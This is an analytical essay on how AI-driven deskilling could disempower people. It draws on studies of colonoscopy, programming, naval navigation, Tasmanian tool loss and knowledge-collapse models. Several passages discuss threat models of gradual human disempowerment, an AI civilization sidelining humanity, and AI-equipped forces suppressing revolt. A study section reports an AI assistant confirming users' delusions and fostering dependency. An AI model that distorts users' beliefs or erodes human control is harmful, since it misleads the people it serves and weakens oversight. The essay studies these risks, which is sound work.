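The distinction holds, but less neatly than the example of the driver and the passenger suggested. People usually need resources and permission as well as skill to do something, which is why engineers locked out of the control room cannot restart the grid. Skill is one ingredient of power-to, and other people or machines can sometimes supply it, as an obedient AI does for the board. Testing the engineers' or the board's knowledge of grid engineering would not show whether anyone has power over them.

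Enfeeblement relates to each of Bales's three forms differently. Skilled people can be dominated, and their skill may even attract domination. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. Enfeebled people would have little labour to offer and would pose little threat, so an AI would have less reason to control them, but it would also have less reason to avoid harming them. On one view that Bales discusses, the mere ability to control people illegitimately counts as domination. On that view, people who depended on a machine that could ignore them would be dominated even if it treated them well.

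Incapacitation is closer to enfeeblement. A society that cannot grow its own food without AI has lost a capacity, but its members can live well while the AI feeds them. If the AI stopped, they could not look after themselves, whereas people who had kept their skills might cope. But a machine cannot simply deliver friendship or meaningful activity. If Rousse is right that people need practice to care about things, losing that practice is already a form of incapacitation, however reliable the machines are.

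Disenfranchisement requires no loss of skill. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. These humans could have excellent engineers, doctors and farmers and still have no say in almost everything the AI civilization does. Bales admits that some people would not call this disempowerment. In the gradual scenario, competent people likewise lose their say over their own economies and governments. Relative disempowerment is much like disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation.

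### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the people in these scenarios are far too passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to further losses, and leave out the negative feedback that could slow or reverse the process. For example, if automation put millions of people out of work, those people might elect a government that restricted it.

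Some historical evidence supports Jedlička's view. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on its use. He also cites reactance, the psychological theory that people try to regain freedoms they feel are under threat. He expects a fight between "anti-AI radicals" and "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on AI. Countries have different institutions, so the fight is less likely to end the same way everywhere.

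Even the British monarchy resisted becoming ceremonial. Charles I and James II both tried to hold on to their power, and Charles was executed in 1649 and James deposed in 1688. People who noticed that they were losing power might also resist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden takeover, leaves time to study it and respond.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but, as Jedlička reports, assume that security forces equipped with AI would keep it in check. People would lose leverage here too, because revolutions have often succeeded when soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, and a government with obedient machines would not have to worry about that. Kulveit and colleagues could also point out that the Luddites lost. The government sent in thousands of troops, and the textile industry mechanized anyway. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers'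 direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

His criticism weakens the scenario as a forecast, because a smooth slide into powerlessness would be historically unusual. It gives less reason to think that people would win if they resisted, since that would depend partly on what they could still do by then.

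Jedlička argues that the workers whom AI displaces are now often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. This is plausible, since lawyers and journalists know how to draft a law or run a campaign. But a strike by skilled professionals puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs their work. The screenwriters went on strike when studios still needed their scripts. If studios could get equally good scripts from AI, the writers would be just as skilled, but their strike would no longer put pressure on the studios.

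Protests, elections and sabotage depend more on numbers and organization than on professional skill. A person doesn't need to understand a data centre to vote against it or cut its power supply. But people who switch off an AI have to live without it. The Luddites could break a machine and go back to making cloth by hand. If the fictional country's citizens shut down the AI that runs their grid when nobody else can run it, they will have no electricity, and the company that owns the AI can wait for them to give in. Their threat to switch it off is credible only if they have kept enough engineers to run the grid or can get help from elsewhere.

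People might try to take control of the AI instead of shutting it down. They would need fewer engineers for this, but they would have to know what instructions to give it and how to check whether it had followed them. Resistance is therefore likely to be easiest early, while people still have both their skills and their jobs. If they wait until the harm is obvious, anticipatory disinvestment may already have left few students in engineering courses.

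## The view that most skill loss takes away no one's power

Few people can shoe a horse, set type by hand or send Morse code, and hardly anyone has less say over their own life as a result. On one view, most deskilling is like this. People stop practising a skill because a machine or another person does the job better, and they go on living and voting as they like. If that is right, a study showing that AI makes people worse at a task is not by itself evidence that AI makes them less powerful.

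### Doing less alone and more together

In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that most deskilling is benign in the long run. When sailors adopted the sextant, which measures the height of a star above the horizon, they lost an older and more detailed way of reading the sky. Satellite navigation later made the sextant unnecessary. The owner of a Ford Model T had to know how to patch a tube and set the ignition timing by ear, which few drivers could do now. Individuals lost skills each time, but ships and cars got better.

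Appiah's explanation is the division of labour. In a small band, anyone could track game, gather plants and make fire. As societies grew, they accumulated more knowledge than one person could hold, so people specialized and relied on others for the rest. In a classic example, no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, millers, miners, chemists and lacquerers. Even the mathematician Andrew Wiles, when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, used results he trusted but had not re-derived.

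New skills also replace old ones. The economist David Autor (2024) notes that farriery and typesetting once paid well, while oncologists, software engineers and patent lawyers did not exist until innovations created a need for them. Appiah expects AI to change expertise similarly, with people spending less time producing first drafts and more time judging them.

Skill loss may also stay narrow. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) expect people to lose skills that they hand over to AI entirely. But they think basic abilities such as working memory and attention may decline less, because these are hard to change. People who train on a memory task get better at that task without becoming sharper in general. Cash and colleagues leave open whether reliance on AI that lasts decades or starts in early childhood would have a larger effect.

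This is a strong case, but the people who lose the old skills are often not the ones who gain the new ones. A typesetter could not simply become an oncologist. He also lost leverage, as Taylor's machinists did, when his employer no longer needed him. Appiah himself cites an operator at an American pulp mill who, after computers took over the controls, told the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff that his job was like riding a powerful horse while "someone is sitting behind you on the saddle holding the reins".

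The history also includes two kinds of harmless skill loss that may not recur with AI. Most people can safely forget how to make a pencil because others still know how, and everyone could forget Morse code if nobody needed telegraphs. But if AI runs a country's power grid, the load still has to be balanced, and there may be no person who knows how to do it. The nearest precedent is probably the pocket calculator, but plenty of people can still do long division.

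In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that earlier tools mostly reorganized mental work and let people specialize. They think AI differs because it also weighs evidence, compares options and recommends what to do. They see the danger as "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over these judgments without deciding which to keep making themselves.

### Which lost skills disempower people

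*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of the AI company Anthropic and three colleagues, gives a rule for telling harmful losses from harmless ones. Two of those colleagues, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment, so the rule comes partly from people who do not think human power is safe.

Sharma and colleagues describe a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking the economy above nature when she otherwise would not. Or she might know and love the forest but be short of time, and let the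 AI write a public comment that gets her position wrong. In that last case she is disempowered even though she still has the skill to write the comment herself.

For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill was "integral to accurate perception, authentic valueception, or value-aligned action". Valueception is the capacity to sense directly what matters to oneself. They give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS, which they count as deskilling but not as a loss of power.

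The rule gives sensible results in many cases. A person who lets an AI fill in her expense forms gives up little that expresses her values, but she may give up a lot if she lets it write her love letters. Someone who can no longer tell reliable sources from unreliable ones has lost an ability integral to accurate perception, and will have trouble noticing the loss.

But "power" has a narrow meaning here. Sharma and colleagues accept that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation, provided he understands it and acts from his own values. By the same standard, a machinist who has lost his leverage can be empowered if he understands why his wages have fallen and his values are still his own. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem, because it reduces the range of actions open to people. Their rule therefore cannot show that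 losing a skill leaves everyone's bargaining power intact.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked for situational disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model screened out those where disempowerment was hardly an issue, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of the human's, though that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels.

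The approximate rates below come from a summary of the study by Anthropic.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

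Handing over actions to Claude was the most common problem at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. Many people let Claude make some decision for them, but very few let it make most of their decisions. Even so, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. This difference gives only limited support to the view that people can hand over technical work without losing power, because it results partly from the rating scheme, which treats help with technical tasks as harmless to users' control over their actions.

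User satisfaction is a poor warning sign. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

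Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that time, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. They could not establish why. People might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people might have started rating it. Users may also have complained less about simple mistakes as Claude improved, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

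All these figures are for potential disempowerment, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own and usually could not tell what a user really valued or what she did afterwards. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's access to medicine. The doctor could disempower the patient, but does so only by acting against what the patient considers his interests. Signs of actual distortion were rarer. They appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgments. These are probably undercounts, since someone who regrets taking an AI's advice has little reason to go back and tell it.

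The study does not measure skill loss. A man who asks Claude to write to his girlfriend may have forgotten how to do it himself, may never have been good at it, or may just be busy, and the conversation could look the same. To find out, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after a long period of use. The study's closest measure is its rating for dependency, which was severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some of these users wrote that they couldn't get through the day without Claude, but describing themselves this way doesn't test what they can do. The study is therefore better evidence that people can be disempowered without losing skills than that losing skills seldom disempowers them.

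### Why the US Navy went back to the stars

The US Navy once judged celestial navigation much as Sharma and colleagues do. The Naval Academy taught the subject for more than a century before cutting the full course in 1998 (Los Angeles Times, *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*, 2015). A skilled navigator with a sextant might find a ship's position to within 1.5 miles, while GPS was already accurate to within feet. Officers also had to learn a complex electronic navigation system, and the admiral in charge of training said "we don't have infinite training time available" (Michigan Public, *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, 2016). By 2006 the Navy had ended all celestial training in the fleet.

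The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators in 2011 and at the academy in 2015. Officials had begun to worry that an enemy could jam GPS, hack it or shoot down the satellites. Ryan Rogers, an officer who taught navigation at the academy, told the Los Angeles Times that the trouble with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". The revival was modest at first. In *Charting a New Course*, an article for the Navy, Arneson (2015) describes three hours of instruction within a longer course.

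The crew of the U.S. Navy assault ship USS Essex has since sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii towards San Diego in six days without GPS or electronic navigation, according to the Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. The Navy's course for ships' navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026), and ships must now practise celestial navigation when crossing the open ocean.

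Appiah uses the same case to support the benign view, since only a few sailors need the skill. That seems right, and it means someone has to make sure those few are trained. The academy could rebuild its course partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and shared its materials.

The Navy's change of mind may count against Sharma and colleagues. Losing the ability to navigate without GPS hardly matters to a driver in a city, who can ask for directions if her phone dies. But a warship's crew in mid-ocean may have nobody to ask, and if it cannot find its way without GPS, it cannot carry out its own decisions when GPS fails.

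A GPS receiver can also show a false position. A crew that trusts it then has an inaccurate belief about reality, which is a problem under Sharma and colleagues' own definition. In 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose about 52 minutes after it left Bermuda. The GPS unit switched to estimating the ship's position, and the autopilot could not detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship ran aground 17 miles off course. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that investigators blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation. In 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 metres. *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024), from Australia's transport safety investigator,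 the ATSB, reports that one of the ship's three GPS units was giving a false position.

Navigational skill is therefore sometimes integral to accurate perception. The rule still holds, but whoever applies it has to decide whether "integral" refers to when the system is working or when it fails. Satellite navigation failures are becoming more common for ships. In October 2026 Britain's maritime agency advised shipowners, ports and yachtsmen to plan for operating without satellite navigation. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) also reports that interference affects hundreds of vessels a day.

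A backup skill may replace only part of what a machine does. British government research estimated that a week without satellite navigation would cost the maritime industry £1.5 billion, £1.31 billion of it at ports. Ports use the satellites' signals to manage traffic and operations, tasks for which a sextant would be little help.

### Skills people value in themselves

Skill loss in medicine raises the same worry about failures, and another unrelated to them. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2019), by the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley, distinguishes skills that matter for their results from skills whose exercise is good in itself.

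When a skill matters for its results, Sparrow and Hatherley ask how likely the AI is to fail and for how long, how important and urgent the task is, and what else doctors could do if it did. A hospital that lost its AI for an hour could put off reading a routine scan but not treating a heart attack. They expect AI to become more reliable, so later generations of doctors should less often need the skills they lack. Another AI could also serve as the backup. They recommend that hospitals keep more than one system where they can, though this may be hard to arrange if every hospital feels obliged to use whichever one performs best.

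Their other worry applies even to an AI that never breaks down and always chooses well. A person who let it reason about her goals for her would no longer exercise practical wisdom, which they think may be essential to a flourishing life. Doctors might similarly lose chances to show care for their patients. That loss matters to people who value caring in itself, not just as a way to produce health.

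Some skills of this kind have little to do with power. Appiah describes a Boston bakery where workers once judged the bread by eye and nose. Their successors used a touch screen and still made good bread, but they knew they weren't really bakers. People who wanted a craft lost something real, but the loss need not have left them less able to run their lives. Practical wisdom is different, because a person who stops reasoning about her own goals risks making value judgments that aren't hers, which Sharma and colleagues would count as disempowerment.

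### Oversight skill, backup skill or neither?

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes that people should not give up the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy. These are the capacities to make informed decisions over a lifetime and to maintain democratic decision-making, along with abilities AI cannot simulate. The paper's example of such an ability is moral judgment. On this approach, people can let a robot vacuum the floor but should not let a chatbot choose whom they date. The list covers much of what people need to direct machines. It does not obviously include restarting a power grid or using a sextant, although one argument for the list imagines an electromagnetic pulse, which could disable electronics.

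Two categories help to sort lost skills more fully. Oversight skills are those people need to direct the machine while it is working, as a taxi passenger needs to notice a wrong turn. Backup skills are those people would need if the machine failed, because no substitute could take over in time.

| | Example | Who has to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight skill** | Judging whether the AI's plan for the grid leaves enough plants in reserve | Whoever directs the AI, or advisers they can trust |
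| **Backup skill** | Restarting the grid by hand | Enough people to do the job, close enough to arrive in time |
| **Neither** | Sending Morse code where telephones and radios work | Nobody, unless they enjoy it |

A skill in the last row may still be worth having for its own sake, and people who lost it may also have lost a job and some leverage. The questions concern only whether people can direct their machines and manage without them.

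Whether a skill matters as a backup depends on circumstances. Celestial navigation matters more as a backup now than it did when few people could jam GPS. It might stop being one if ships carried a reliable, independent system that needed no satellites. A skill can also serve both as a backup and as a way to catch a machine's errors. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Navy's course for navigators, starts his students on paper charts and sextants partly so that they can later look at a computer display and think "that doesn't look right".

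Whether losing arithmetic skills takes away someone's power may depend on which skills are lost. An engineer with a calculator rarely needs to do long division by hand, and if the calculator breaks she can borrow another. But she still needs a feel for numbers, because without it she won't notice that she has typed an extra zero and specified a beam ten times too weak.

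## When does individual skill loss become a society's loss?

An engineer who loses her feel for numbers can ask a colleague to check her beam calculations. People can also lose a skill at levels between the individual and the whole society, and the remedy differs at each level.

| Level | Example of a loss | What could bring the skill back |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | One engineer can no longer restart the grid | Practice |
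| **Occupation** | Grid engineers in general no longer can | Retired engineers, teachers, colleagues abroad |
| **Institution** | The grid company cannot, whoever works there | New staff, or a rebuilt team with its tools and records |
| **Civilization** | Nobody anywhere can | Rediscovery |

A country whose own people have all lost the skill falls between the last two rows, since it may still get help from abroad. The levels are not strictly nested, because an occupation extends across many institutions and an institution usually needs several occupations working together. Most of the evidence about AI concerns the first row, so conclusions about the last row need further argument.

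### Experts out of practice

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI only on some dates, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

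Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small.

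Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's prompts and looked less carefully without them. But the comparison was not randomized, and the centres also got busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

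The examinations with AI also give some reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole drop. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before AI was introduced. Either the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or part of the drop came from changes in the workload or the patients. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

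In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that such doctors may redirect their attention rather than lose it. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about what she finds. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

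A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
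| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end. The result may differ from Poland's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so a modest change in their skill would be easy to miss.

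A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI, and the doctors who had been good at the start improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but points out that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), uses the same data to suggest that the AI may have been distracting doctors with trivial growths, since they found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI.

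Experienced doctors may therefore lose some vigilance while they work with AI, but the evidence comes mainly from one study. Even if that study is right, the loss happened over three months and might take no longer to reverse. The Polish doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like and could have taught a student to find one.

### People who never learn

Some people never acquire the skill. *AI as Teammate* calls this never-skilling and distinguishes it from mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that appears sound.

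In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of code for programs that do several things at once, and gave them two small tasks that required it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

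The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is an oversight skill. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI got better at it because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

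Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers let it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI. Two let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions.

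The session lasted about an hour, and Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict long-term skill. The assistant was a chatbot that waited for questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer instructions. Schools and employers may recognize a problem from the early pilots, in which some participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The share was 35% in the first pilot and about a quarter in the next, after a stricter warning.

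AI does not always make people learn less. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, but the result is plausible, since a beginner can learn from an AI that points out what she has missed.

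AI endangers society more when it prevents people from learning a skill than when it makes experts rusty. Suppose the fictional country with the AI-run grid has 1,000 engineers who each work for 40 years, so 25 retire and 25 join every year. If all 1,000 grow rusty, they need a refresher course. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and they can often teach it or recognize good work even when their own is poor.

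Now suppose that the company always employs 1,000 engineers, and the veterans keep the skill but the newcomers never learn it. After five years, 875 engineers still have the skill, and a test of the whole workforce would show only a small decline. After 20 years, 500 have it, and the youngest of them is halfway through her career. After 40 years, nobody has it.

Rustiness is the more urgent problem if the grid fails tomorrow. But it does not pass to the next generation, whereas people who never learned a skill cannot teach it. Rustiness is also easier to study, because researchers can test the same person before and after she uses AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the missing evidence the "stock-formation gap". Current data cover how people use the skills they already have much better than whether the next generation is forming its own.

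### How many learners does a skill need?

The 1,000 engineers lost their skill because no newcomer learned it. A society can also lose a skill that some people are still learning, if there are too few of them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen, built to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had apparently lost some of their more complex tools.

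In the model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up less skilled than that person. Occasionally someone surpasses that person through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies them instead. A skill survives if these improvements make up for the usual losses, and improvements are more likely when more people try to learn the skill.

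The average skill changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here *a* is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, *b* is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn the skill and can serve as models for others. The natural logarithm, ln N, appears because the best of a large group tends to be further above average than the best of a small one, though each extra person adds less than the last. The 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution Henrich chose to describe the copies, a lopsided curve on which the average result is a little better than the most common one.

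Average skill rises if the result is positive and falls if it is negative. It stays level when N equals *e*^(*a*/*b* − 0.577), where *e* is about 2.718. A skill that is hard to copy has a high *a* relative to *b*, so more people are needed to maintain it. The following figures assume that *b* is 1.

| | Pool needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 5,000 people | Change per generation with 1,000 people |
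|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier skill (a/b = 7)** | About 616 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| **Harder skill (a/b = 9)** | About 4,550 | +0.1 | −1.5 |

If the pool shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill, but more slowly, and get steadily worse at the harder one. Henrich expects the harder skill to keep declining until people settle for something simpler, such as a plain spear instead of one with a barbed bone point.

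N counts only part of the population. Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact, then excludes children, the sex that did not do the task, and people too old to take up new practices, which leaves an N of about 800. *Effective population size and cultural evolution*, which uses a computer model based partly on Henrich's, also shows that the number of people who matter for a skill can differ from both the census population and the number of possible teachers.

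Delegating work to AI can therefore shrink N, the number of people who learn a skill, even when the population doesn't shrink. A country of 50 million people might have 5,000 who learn to run a grid by hand. If AI takes over and only 1,000 still learn, the effect in the model is the same as losing four-fifths of the engineers. Average skill would fall with each generation even if most of the remaining engineers were excellent.

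The figures 616 and 4,550 come from ratios chosen as examples, so they don't show how many engineers a real grid needs. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate *a* and *b* by experiment, and both may be very different in a modern society. Textbooks, recordings and simulators make copying more accurate, which reduces *a*, and a good AI tutor might reduce it further. But if every student learned from the same AI and made the same mistakes, their results would vary less, which would reduce *b*, and fewer of them would stumble on an improvement. Halving *b* in the easier case raises the number of people needed from 616 to about 675,000.

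### What happened in Tasmania

People first walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while mainland Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians lost some tools rather than never having invented them. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, the stone tools improved slightly. This fits the model, in which a smaller pool of learners can lose a difficult skill and still get better at an easy one.

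People may also give up a tool because they no longer want it. Some archaeologists think that grease and ochre kept the Tasmanians at least as warm as fitted clothes would have, and that they had little reason to fish when they could eat seals and seabirds. Henrich answers that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived on similar food in a colder place, yet had bows, fishing nets, fine bone tools and sewn capes. The evidence about Tasmanian fishing is in doubt, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich says his argument does not depend on that evidence.

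The anthropologist Dwight Read objects to the model itself. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, whose subtitle asks whether the Tasmanians simply had "adequate technology", he argues that the model predicts more complex tools in larger groups. Henrich (2006) defended the model and explained that by "skill" he had also meant knowledge. Read replied in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that data from hunter-gatherer groups plainly contradict the prediction.

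Other critics have since said that models of this kind fit the archaeological record poorly, while their opponents cite research linking larger populations to more innovation. Some critics also suspect that the result depends on using the Gumbel curve. If learners' results followed the more familiar bell curve, outstanding results would be rarer and a larger pool of learners would help less.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that having fewer learners causes a society to lose skills, and even weaker evidence that this would happen in countries with libraries and engineering schools. The model still helps explain how a society could lose a skill even if nobody forgets it and every generation tries to learn it. This requires only that learners usually end up less skilled than the people they copy, and that too few people try to learn.

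### Asking instead of finding out

Henrich's learners try to copy the best person they can find, but Russell warns that with AI, people may not bother to learn at all. In 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu, with Kong and Ozdaglar, published a model of how this could erode a society's shared knowledge, a result they call knowledge collapse. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains and criticizes the model.

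The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as the principles of medicine, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge, perhaps by discussing the case with colleagues. She has no reason to consider this second benefit when deciding how hard to think, because it goes mostly to other people.

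Suppose an AI tells a doctor what is wrong with her patient. She has less reason to work out the diagnosis herself, and her colleagues learn less from her. If most doctors do the same, the medical knowledge they share slowly goes out of date or drops out of use. The AI then gives worse advice, because it draws on that knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi express the central step in a simplified equation:

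G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is this year's stock of general knowledge, and G′ is next year's. Each year, a fraction δ of the stock is lost, while people's effort *e* replenishes it at a rate λ. The stock is steady when additions equal losses. If 5% is lost each year and people permanently halve their effort, the stock eventually halves too.

Whether a society's stock of general knowledge collapses depends on how much people cut their own effort as AI improves. If AI becomes 10% more accurate and doctors put in 2% less effort, the stock shrinks slightly and then stabilizes. If they put in 20% less, the loss can feed on itself, because a doctor with less general knowledge gets less use out of what she learns about a patient, and so has even less reason to make the effort. Beyond a certain point, the society slides into a state in which people know little. A more accurate AI could then leave people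 worse off overall, even though each piece of its advice was better.

Nobody has measured this reaction well enough to say which case is realistic. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Its users posted roughly a quarter fewer questions in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. The drop looks like the loss of contributions to shared knowledge in the theoretical model, but the discussions may have moved to private chats or company websites. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and add to general knowledge that way.

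Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model divides knowledge too rigidly into two kinds, assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, depends on a reaction that nobody has measured, and resembles many earlier alarms about technology. They also consider its remedy, keeping AI less accurate than it could be, politically unrealistic, though that objection doesn't count against the danger itself. They prefer to strengthen the ways people collect and check what others have learned.

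The assumption about general knowledge is probably the model's weakest, since AI can make discoveries as well as apply them. But correcting it changes the kind of loss and may not prevent it. If AI made the medical discoveries, medical knowledge could grow while fewer and fewer doctors understood any of it.

The collapse may also limit itself. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) starts from an older puzzle about animals and people who can either learn for themselves or copy others, which takes less effort. Copying spreads while most of the available answers are up to date. But as the world changes, the copied answers become outdated, and eventually some individuals do better by learning for themselves again. Le applies this to people who can ask an AI trained partly on what they write. When too many of them ask, the AI becomes less reliable, until some people do just as well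 by finding out for themselves. The model still requires some people to keep learning for themselves, but some always have a reason to do so.

People can slow the decline only if they notice that the answers have got worse and still know how to find better ones. Programmers who have never learned to find errors might do neither. A general shortage of people who can learn independently would therefore be more dangerous than a temporary fall in effort.

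### Lost by an institution, kept by a few

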